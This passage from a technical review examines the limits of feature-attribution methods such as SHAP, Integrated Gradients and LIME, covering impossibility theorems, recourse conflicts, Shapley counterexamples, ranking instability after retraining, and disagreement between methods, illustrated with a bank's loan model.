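The guarantee for the gradient is also limited, because the safe range depends on the model. Every smooth model with a non-zero slope at $x$ has some $\delta$ that works, but no single $\delta$ works for a whole class of models unless something limits their curvature. ReLU networks have no such limit, since their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* gives an extreme example, a class of almost linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles, where the gradient at a point depends on the wiggle and gives no information about the overall trend.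 The paper also proves that bounding both the gradient and its rate of change makes the gradient informative about the model elsewhere, but bounding the gradient alone is not enough. A developer who cannot guarantee these bounds for the whole model could instead certify a radius around each input within which the gradient changes slowly.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case bound is weak evidence about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the one-feature models $f(x) = ax^n - x$. They find that the attribution has the wrong sign for at least about 28.6 per cent of these models.

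The case $n = 2$ is enough to see where such a figure comes from. Draw $a$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the input lie between 0.7 and 1. The slope at $x$ is $2ax - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/(2x)$. For a baseline with mean zero the attribution is

$$\phi = a\big(x^2 - \mathbb{E}[X^2]\big) - x$$

and this is negative for every $a$ in the range, because $ax^2 \le x^2 < x$. The sign is therefore wrong whenever the slope is positive, which happens for a fraction

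$$1 - \frac{1}{2x}$$

of the models. At $x = 0.7$ this is $1 - 1/1.4$, or 28.6 per cent, and it approaches one half as $x$ approaches 1. The sign is the same for every model in the family, so someone who relies on it would do equally well by always answering "falling" without computing anything.

The result is stronger evidence against the sign rule than against the attribution. A user who knows that the model has the form $ax^2 - x$ can solve the formula above for $a$ (unless $x^2 = \mathbb{E}[X^2]$) and recover the slope exactly. A suitable threshold on $\phi$ would then separate rising from falling models without error, but she couldn't find that threshold without knowing the model's form.

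The calculation also depends on the baseline having mean zero. With a single reference value of 0.8 and an input of 0.85, the attribution is $0.05(1.65a - 1)$. The attribution turns positive at $a = 0.606$ and the slope at $a = 0.588$, so the attribution has the wrong sign for only about 2 per cent of the models. With the same reference value and an input of 0.7, the sign is wrong for 95 per cent, mainly because the baseline now lies above the input. Dividing the attribution by $x - 0.8$ corrects for that and reduces the errors to about 5 per cent. So 28.6 per cent is not a general error rate for SHAP, and a baseline close to the input can give far fewer errors.

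### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on neural networks, since people don't train polynomials in practice. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset. They computed attributions for 20 test inputs and posed the recourse and spurious-feature questions, finding the true answers by running the networks on inputs with the feature changed. They then compared the attributions with 40 thresholds and recorded how often each threshold gave the right answer.

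Plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useful test has a curve well above the diagonal, which is what random guessing produces. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over real cases here, so a method that fails only on strange models could still score well.

SHAP and IG performed close to chance on almost every task. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance.

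The tabular results are the more telling ones. The local methods faced the same networks and the same questions, so where they rose above the diagonal, the question was answerable and SHAP and IG missed the answer. The ROC curve is also generous to a method, because it includes thresholds that a user could choose only if she already knew the true answers. If SHAP had needed only a better cut-off than zero, as in the polynomial family, its curve would have risen above the diagonal. (A more elaborate test that reads all the attributions together might still extract something that a threshold misses.)

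The image results are harder to interpret. If the gradient does no better than SHAP, completeness can't be the only reason for the failure. A single pixel may also have so little influence that its effect changes direction within the range tested, which would put these tasks outside the small range where the gradient is reliable.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can compute SHAP values can also run the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues suggest using the model directly to answer the question at hand. To test whether the output depends on a feature, a user can set the feature to random values within the range, run the model on each, and reject the null hypothesis of no dependence if the output changes.

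A bound on the slope is enough to say how many runs this takes. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in a range of total width $\delta$ it differs from the current output by at least $\varepsilon$. It must then differ by more than zero at every point less than $\varepsilon / L$ from there. That stretch has length $2\varepsilon / L$, so a random query lands in it with probability $2\varepsilon / (L\delta)$, and $n$ queries give

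$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of about 92 per cent. The specificity is 1, because the output of a model that ignores the feature never changes. IG needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations and is less reliable on the same question.

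Two details in the derivation need correcting. The paper's main text rejects the null hypothesis when the change exceeds $\varepsilon$, while the appendix rejects it when the change exceeds 0. Only the appendix's rule gives the formula. Under the main text's rule, the sensitivity is zero if the largest change is exactly $\varepsilon$, because no query can exceed it. The factor of 2 also assumes that the peak lies far enough inside the range. If the peak lies at the edge, half of the stretch around it falls outside the range, the probability per query drops to 0.2, and five queries give a sensitivity of only 67 per cent. Twelve queries bring the sensitivity back above 92 per cent.

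For one feature, evenly spaced queries are better than random ones. With three evenly spaced values, every point of the range is within 0.0084 of a query, and the slope bound then guarantees that the output changes for at least one of the three values. The auditor could be certain after four runs, including one for the current output, as long as she can measure changes of about 0.0016.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features change together. If $L$ bounds the change in output relative to the largest change in any one feature, a random query over ten features succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are needed. By their formula, that many queries have an 88 per cent chance of success, and matching the 92 per cent of the one-feature case would take roughly 24,000. Finding a peak in a corner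 of the range would take about 25 million random queries, although a regular grid of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points would still be certain to find it. Testing the ten features one at a time takes few queries but misses any effect that appears only when two of them change at once.

The guarantee also requires a correct bound on the slope. If the true $L$ is 10 instead of 1, five queries have a sensitivity of 18 per cent even with a peak well inside the range. For a large network, the user may have no useful bound. She still learns the exact output at every point she tries, which no complete and linear attribution provides for a range away from the baseline. Activation patching, which replaces an activation inside a network and measures the effect on the output, is a direct query in this sense.

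*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies the idea to lending. It scores features by enumerating the inputs that a rejected applicant could reach, and compares the results with those of SHAP and LIME, which it describes as widely used in the lending industry. Each explanation named up to four features, the number that US practice recommends for a notice of refusal. In one reported case, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent had to change two or more together, and 22.2 per cent could not reverse it at all. SHAP and LIME still list features for applicants in the last group, but acting on those lists cannot reverse the decision. The paper also tested versions of both methods that set the attribution of unchangeable features to zero. This removes advice such as becoming younger, but the methods may still highlight features that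 an applicant can change without affecting the decision.

### Objections

Some practitioners would reply that they never wanted a guarantee for every conceivable model. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a general defence of this kind, though not a reply to the theorem. It reports that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP usually gave "a quite coherent picture" of a model, but acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of accuracy on the questions at issue here. In the theorem's proof, SHAP and IG must agree exactly because the model has no interactions, yet both are equally uninformative about how the model behaves near the input.

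*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues, for a different set of counterexamples, that the failures are widespread and persist when the model's output has a bounded slope, which rules out implausible jumps. Critics could object that the earlier examples were picked from a small number of possible cases, or that they worked only because they treated class labels as numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues also remark that bounding the slope does not remove the problem for complete and linear methods. In the example from the proof, most attributions were still compatible with both a rising and a falling model when slopes were limited to between −1 and 1.

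The experiments used small networks. This doesn't weaken the theorem, whose counterexample needed only two hidden units, but the average results might not carry over to larger networks. Training on more data could produce models whose local slopes are more closely related to their average outputs, and experiments with ten networks per dataset can't rule that out.

The complaint about single pixels is stronger, because people usually read an attribution map as a picture of regions and don't ask whether one pixel should be slightly brighter. The watermark example showed that summing attributions over pixels doesn't avoid the worst case, but the methods could still do much better on average over realistic regions than over single pixels. The image experiments therefore give little reason to reject SHAP or IG for questions about whole objects, and no reason to trust them.

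Perhaps the fairest objection is that SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a set of slides hosted by the US association of insurance regulators, Sheh warns against any mismatch between what an application requires and what a technique can deliver. He adds that a SHAP value is valid only for the specific instance. On this view, the theorem is a criticism of a misuse of SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues would largely agree, since they advise defining the end-task first and then choosing or building a method for it. But the misuse is common enough to matter, because most applicants read a notice of refusal as advice, whatever the formula behind it was designed to measure.

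The auditor can go wrong in a similar way if she confuses features that are irrelevant to the target with features that are irrelevant to the model. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, IG, LIME and the gradient all give non-zero attributions to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose a blood test measures a disease marker plus noise from the machine, and a second feature records the noise alone. A good model subtracts the noise from the test result. The second feature reveals nothing about the disease by itself, so its attribution would mislead a researcher looking for causes of the disease. It would not mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, because the model does depend on that feature. Completeness does not cause this failure, and switching to the gradient would not fix it.

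### Guarantees under added assumptions

If SHAP fails because the class of models is too rich, one remedy is to restrict the class. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* proves that SHAP becomes informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points. But the paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the plausible models even slightly. In the proof, that reduction comes from completeness, because the model's average output can be worked out from the attributions. The bank could publish that average, and the applicant would learn nothing from it about closing an account.

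Two other results in the paper support this reading. When all the data lie on the diagonal of a square and the average output is already known, SHAP is uninformative even for simple step functions on a grid, because one can adjust the model off the diagonal to produce any attributions needed. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature functions if each function can be a tree of any depth. SHAP is usually said to be provably right in this setting, a point that comes up in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors. SHAP does correctly return each feature's own term there, relative to its average, but that gives the function's value at only one point, and its value at the next point could be anything.

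Another option is to change the definition of SHAP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a new definition that it says avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, and it identifies families of classifiers for which computing the new scores is tractable. It also proposes changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the known limitations with a negligible effect on performance. Avoiding the known cases does not prove that no others exist, and if the new scores are still complete and linear in the model's output, the theorem still applies to them. Averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, as Caraker and colleagues do to make rankings stable, does not help either, because a stable ranking can still point the applicant in the wrong direction.

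A stronger guarantee is available for the separate question of whether one can drop a feature from the model. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail badly. They construct a model on data arranged in a ring where one feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on that feature. SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs at those combinations can be set to cancel the feature's effect on the real data when the SHAP value is computed.

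Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unrealistic combinations. If the SHAP value is zero at every point that such shuffling could produce, the model ignores the feature everywhere in that region, which includes the real data. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, they also prove that an average absolute SHAP value of at most $\epsilon$ on the shuffled distribution guarantees a model $g$ without the feature such that

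$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2 \epsilon$$

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, with an extra term for sampling error. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it uses attributions at many inputs and concerns the model as a whole.

The bound is loose, however. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the inequality is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025. The bound also averages the error over the shuffled data. If real applicants fall in a small part of the shuffled distribution, the error on them could be large even when the average is tiny. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffling step to people who already use SHAP to select features, but they do not recommend SHAP as the first choice for that task. For the auditor, the need for this step means that small SHAP values on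 the bank's own records are not enough to clear the postcode.

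## Other proofs that desirable properties conflict

The random-guessing theorem concerns what the attributions for one fixed input reveal about an unknown model. A user who knows the model perfectly can still face conflicts between desirable properties when she compares the attributions of neighbouring inputs, or when the bank retrains the model. Some of these conflicts also affect the gradient and other methods to which the theorem does not apply.

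### Attributions that change while the slopes stay the same

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function, with fixed weights and intercept, within each one. One might therefore want each feature's attribution to be constant within a region too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call this property weak dependence on the input. The gradient has it, but they prove that no method that accounts for the model's output can have it in general.

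The proof for complete methods uses the fact that weakly dependent attributions, and therefore their sum, stay the same as $x$ moves within a region. Completeness makes that sum equal to $f(x)$ minus a constant, so $f$ would have to be constant on the region. This is false if changing any feature there changes the output.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own result is stronger because they require less than completeness, only that some formula recover the output from the attributions and the input. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradient is enough, since multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the products gives the output. But the gradient is also $(3, 2)$ for $3x_1 + 2x_2 + 7$, so it fails once models can have different intercepts. With $D$ features, the function on each linear region has $D + 1$ parameters, too many for $D$ attributions to encode. This argument relies on an unstated assumption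 that attributions vary continuously with the parameters, because a discontinuous rule could encode $D + 1$ real numbers in $D$. Comparing the output with a baseline's output helps only in special cases, such as when the network has no intercepts or the input and baseline lie in the same region.

Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither feature exceeds 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, IG gives these attributions:

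| Input | Slopes at the input | IG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The second feature looks more important at the first input and less important at the last, although at all three inputs a small change to the first feature has three times the effect of the same change to the second. This mismatch does not depend on the original function's jump to zero outside the two regions, which no ReLU network can reproduce exactly. The function $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ agrees with the original in both regions and has no interactions between features, so SHAP and every other complete and linear method gives the same three answers.

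IG's attribution of 10 to the first feature at $(4,4)$ is correct, because that feature added 10 along the path from zero. But a user may read the 10 as a slope, and the proof shows that no single set of numbers can give both the features' contributions and their slopes. This conflict arises within a single model, even one the user knows completely, whereas the random-guessing theorem depends on which other models might have produced the attributions.

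Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to attribute the output to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and more generally $f(kx) = k f(x)$ for every $k > 0$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ gives $f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x$. Biases behave like weights on extra inputs that always equal 1, so for a network with biases

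$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x) \cdot x + \nabla_b f(x) \cdot b$$

where $b$ now lists all the biases in the network. Take the saturated model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which has two biases, both equal to 1. At $x = 2$ the input contributes 0, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias 0. At $x = 0.5$ the three contributions are 0.5, 1 and −1, which sum to the output of 0.5. The gradients in the formula are constant within each region, and together with the input they recover the output exactly, so the full gradient has both properties.

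This solution offers little to a loan applicant, who cannot change the biases in the bank's model. A large network may also have far more biases than anyone can inspect. To combine the attributions into one image, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale the bias terms of each convolutional filter and add them to the input's own map. They acknowledge that the result, FullGrad, is an ordinary attribution map, so it cannot have both properties. FullGrad did well in their tests of which pixels matter to image classifiers, but badly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, which depends on the sign that the absolute value discards.

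### Continuous attributions and recourse

Suppose a bank's model approves applicants when a feature $x$ satisfies $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$ and refuses those in between, and an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1.5. An applicant at −0.8 can reach only the lower boundary, so an attribution that points towards recourse must be negative there. An applicant at 0.8 can reach only the upper boundary, so the attribution must be positive there. If the attribution changes continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, because refused applicants outside that interval can reach only one boundary and the attribution must point towards it. An applicant with zero attribution could therefore get the loan by moving in either direction, but the attribution indicates neither.

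*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) turns this argument into a general theorem. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input would satisfy the user, the attribution points towards such an input, regardless of the attribution's size. For any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. With many features, the proof places the one-dimensional example along a line through the input space.

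The conflict exists only if the applicant can change the feature by at least 1 but less than 2. If she could change it by less than 1, applicants near the middle would have no recourse, and the attribution could harmlessly pass through zero there. If she could change it by 2 or more, everyone the model refuses could reach the upper boundary, and a constant positive attribution would work. For a user who wants to raise the output of $f(x) = x^2$ by some amount $\tau$, however, the conflict exists whenever she can change $x$ by at least $\sqrt{\tau}$.

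SmoothGrad fails on $x^2$ only at $x = 0$, where its attribution, $2x$, is zero although a move in either direction would raise the output. IG can fail over a much wider range of inputs. Fokkema and colleagues consider the model $e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. Since there is only one feature, IG must return $f(x) - 1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. If users read this attribution as a direction, they all move left, including those far to the right of zero, for whom any leftward move within reach would raise the output.

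Another example is a model that rejects profile pictures when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Its score is the squared difference between their average brightnesses, so the user can get a picture accepted by darkening either one. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and the standard version of LIME gave every pixel a value of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative value, and a version of LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel the same large positive value. None of these maps shows that the user should treat the person and the background differently.

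The theorem does not assume completeness or linearity, so it also applies to the gradient. Anyone who can query the model can easily provide recourse alone by finding the nearest approved input and reporting the difference. In the bank's example this advice is always correct, but it switches from "decrease" to "increase" at zero, so two nearly identical applicants may get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues put recourse ahead of continuity, which seems right, since an applicant is better off with correct advice than with advice that resembles what similar applicants receive. They also warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. Every point with more than one nearest approved input has a neighbourhood of people who could receive very different advice after a small change in their data, even though such points may take up no volume.

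The conflict disappears if the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The nearest approved input is then unique and changes continuously as the applicant's input changes. A linear classifier's approved region is convex, but the bank's is not, because it has two separate parts. Replacing the input feature with distance from the middle also removes the conflict, because "increase it" is then correct for every refused applicant.

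Fokkema and colleagues also suggest, as a preliminary idea, returning a set of attributions instead of one, so that an applicant at zero would see both options. If the set includes only moves within her reach, the second option still appears abruptly at −0.5. If it always lists both moves, $-1 - x$ and $1 - x$, the list changes continuously and the applicant can judge which change she can make.

### Features that SHAP ranks above those that fix the decision

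Recourse identifies features by what has to change. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, instead look for sets of features that guarantee the current decision when held at their current values, whatever the other features do. They keep only the minimal sets, which lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. Irrelevant features are never needed to keep the decision or to change it.

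One might expect SHAP to give irrelevant features a score of zero. A second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), contains a counterexample with four yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three features is 0. Its truth table has 16 rows, which reduce to four because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are interchangeable:

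| Zeros among $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Combinations | Output if $x_4 = 0$ | Output if $x_4 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 0. Holding the first three features at 1 keeps the output at 0 for any value of $x_4$. If any of the three is free, it can become 0 and change the output to 1. So $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are relevant and $x_4$ is not.

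For SHAP, let the baseline be all 16 inputs with equal weight, and switch the features to 1 in random order. If $k$ of the first three have already switched when $x_4$ does, the average output rises by $\tfrac{3}{16}$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ or 0 for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$. Each $k$ is equally likely, so

$$\phi_4 = \tfrac14\left(\tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 0\right) = \tfrac{11}{64} \approx 0.17$$

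Completeness supplies the rest. The average output is $\tfrac{3}{16}$, so the attributions must sum to $-\tfrac{3}{16}$, and the other three features share what remains equally:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \phi_3 = \tfrac13\left(-\tfrac{3}{16} - \tfrac{11}{64}\right) = -\tfrac{23}{192} \approx -0.12$$

The only irrelevant feature has the largest attribution in absolute value. The opposite error can occur with only three features. If $x_3$ determines whether the model outputs $x_1$ or $x_2$, then $x_3$ is relevant at $(1,1,1)$, but its SHAP value is exactly zero.

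Whether this refutes SHAP depends on the question SHAP is used to answer. The feature $x_4$ plays no part in determining this decision, but the model does use it. At $(1,1,0,1)$, for example, setting $x_4$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. SHAP averages over such inputs, and its non-zero score would be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model depends on $x_4$. But someone who takes the largest attribution as the main reason for the refusal would be misled. The counterexample doesn't rely on a worst case over unknown models, since the user can see the whole truth table. It is also narrower than the random-guessing theorem, because it concerns only Shapley values computed from average outputs.

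Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such failures occur for every number of features from four upwards, but not that they are common. They give lower bounds on the number of affected functions, which they describe as fairly loose. For a non-zero score on an irrelevant feature, the bound is roughly $2^{2^{n-1}}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of $n$ features. With four features this is about 256 out of 65,536, and the guaranteed share shrinks as $n$ grows. According to the paper, NeurIPS did not accept it in 2023.

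The SHAP software adds errors of its own. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* found that it ranked all the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values in only 3.5 per cent of 3,200 cases from six Boolean datasets.

Later papers keep the Shapley formula and change the value function, which assigns a worth to each set of known features. In SHAP this is the model's average output when the features in the set have their current values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attribute SHAP's flaws entirely to this value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model of two binary features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $-\tfrac12$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $\tfrac32$ if $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1)$ the first feature alone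 guarantees the output, yet SHAP gives it 0 and gives the second feature $\tfrac14$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average from $\tfrac34$ to 1, but learning it second lowers the average from $\tfrac54$ to 1, and the two effects cancel. The model's outputs are ordinary numbers, so the example doesn't depend on treating class labels as quantities.

The replacement gives a set of features a worth of 1 if they guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ receive $\tfrac13$ each and $x_4$ receives 0. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ receives 1. Because these scores sum to 1 whatever the model's output, they are not complete, and the proof of the random-guessing theorem does not cover them. But they are no better for recourse, because if a model has one feature and its output varies, that feature scores 1 whether the output rises or falls with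 it.

The change makes a large difference to rankings. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) compares rankings using an overlap measure that equals 1 when they are identical. On two datasets, the paper's two new scores overlapped by 0.97 on average with each other, but by only 0.10 and 0.13 with SHAP. The new scores are probably also harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that, for one class of logical circuits, exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would also decide which features are relevant, so it can't be done efficiently for these circuits unless P = NP.

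### Rankings that change when the bank retrains its model

An attribution that describes one model perfectly may not describe a retrained one. In a May 2026 preprint, Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. They want a ranking to follow each model's scores, to stay the same after retraining, and to order every pair of features (their sense of "complete").

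If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, the Rashomon set (the models that fit the data about equally well) may include a model A that scores income higher and a model B that scores the ratio higher. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of these features first, so it contradicts either A or B. In that case, no ranking can meet all three requirements, which are to order every pair, to agree with each model, and to be the same for all models.

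The proof needs only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Correlation between the features is a reason to expect such models, but the proof doesn't use it. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside model A produces a model with the same expected error and the two scores exchanged. But real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. If income predicts repayment better than the other feature does, every retrained model may score it higher, and a single ranking can then satisfy all three requirements for this pair. Caraker and colleagues claim that the conflict is inevitable at any positive correlation, but they acknowledge that one step of their argument is informal. Another step assumes that both orders are equally likely, which requires both the data and the training algorithm to be symmetric in the two features.

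The conflict affects even models for which the random-guessing theorem causes no difficulty. In a linear model, SHAP values reveal the weights, but retraining can move most of the weight from one of two correlated features to the other. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, often keeps only one of the two. The preprint's claim that it always does so is too strong, because lasso can keep both when the penalty is small. The argument would also apply to a ranking of a network's internal components, if one could match components across training runs.

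For gradient-boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, Caraker and colleagues estimate how unequal the scores become. Whichever feature the first tree splits on absorbs the signal that the two features share. The other keeps a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of its variance, where $\rho$ is their correlation. If the number of splits on each feature follows this fraction, and importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

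$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ the first feature would look 2.8 times as important as the other. Their own measurements of split counts, for 100 trees and 30 random seeds, fit this formula poorly:

| | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
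| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |

At depth 3, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. An adjusted formula, $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ fitted at about 0.6, works better for trees of depth 1 and gives about 1.6 at $\rho = 0.8$. Caraker and colleagues describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

This mismatch affects how much weight to give the preprint's computer-checked proofs. Caraker and colleagues formalised their work in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and report 305 theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms. Only 80 have proofs of five lines or more. The main theorem assumes that models with opposite scores exist, and Lean verifies that no ranking can then meet the three requirements. For boosted trees, Lean verifies that the ratio follows from the assumed split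 counts and the assumption that importance is proportional to them. It cannot check whether real software behaves that way, and the measurements suggest that it mostly doesn't. Lean also cannot verify the surveys and experiments.

The evidence on how often rankings change is therefore empirical. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They consider this a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32 per cent chance of detecting instability at its 10 per cent threshold. In their introduction, they describe the same figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. That is a stronger claim than the abstract's, since two minor features can swap places without changing which feature ranks first. On a breast-cancer dataset, they report that the order of one pair of features flipped 48 per cent of the time across retrained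 models, close to the 50 per cent expected if the order were random.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages the importance scores. The number of models needed to separate two features is

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between their average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If the noise is three times the gap, 25 models are enough. For interchangeable features the gap is zero and no number suffices, so DASH reports a tie and gives up the third requirement. Averaging does not usually produce the tie by itself, because the averages of a finite number of models still differ by chance. The user needs a significance test to decide when a difference is too small to count.

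DASH is Caraker and colleagues' own software, and their preprint both analyses it and promotes it to practitioners and regulators. Their claim that it is optimal applies only to unbiased ways of combining scores across models. A developer who wants to know which features a training procedure tends to rely on can reasonably use such an average. But the bank deploys one model, and the applicant needs to know about that model. If it relies mainly on her debt-to-income ratio, a tie between the ratio and her income may be stable, but it describes the training procedure rather than the bank's model.

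## How often attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can rank the features differently for the same model and prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens and asked data scientists what they do about it. The figures below come from the 2024 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

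### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewers recruited participants through explainable machine-learning groups and mailing lists, so the 84 per cent applies to regular users of these tools, not to data scientists in general.

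Hardly anyone compared the attributions number by number. All but one of the interviewees thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. They looked at cruder things:

- 21 relied on which features came top, usually the first five to ten
- 19 checked whether each top feature counted for or against the prediction
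- 18 checked the order of the top features
- 16 checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score

One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. A bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only if it came with the first explanation.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, and a lower value on any of them means stronger disagreement. Suppose two complete methods explain the refused applicant's score of 0.35, which is 0.25 below the average. The numbers are invented, and features are ranked by the absolute size of their attributions.

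| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit score | −0.30 | 1 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −0.20 | 2 | −0.15 | 3 |
| Income | +0.12 | 3 | −0.08 | 4 |
| Open accounts | +0.08 | 4 | −0.18 | 2 |
| Years employed | +0.05 | 5 | −0.04 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only each method's top $k$ features. With $k = 3$, the two methods' top features have the credit score and the debt ratio in common. The other two measures use any set of features the user selects, which here is all five.

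| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both methods include | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.70 |
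| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.80 |

Spearman's correlation depends on the difference $d_j$ between the two ranks of each feature. For $p$ features without ties it is

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0)}{5 \times 24} = 0.70$$

For pairwise rank agreement, the methods differ on two of the ten pairs, because B ranks open accounts above both the debt ratio and income, while the other method ranks it below them.

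The same two explanations therefore score between 0 and 0.80, depending on the measure of agreement. The applicant's credit score counts against her under A and in her favour under B. This difference would matter most to her, but the high scores hide it. Ranking the features from most positive to most negative, instead of by size, would lower the rank correlation from 0.70 to −0.50. Checking completeness would not reveal the conflict either, because both columns sum to −0.25.

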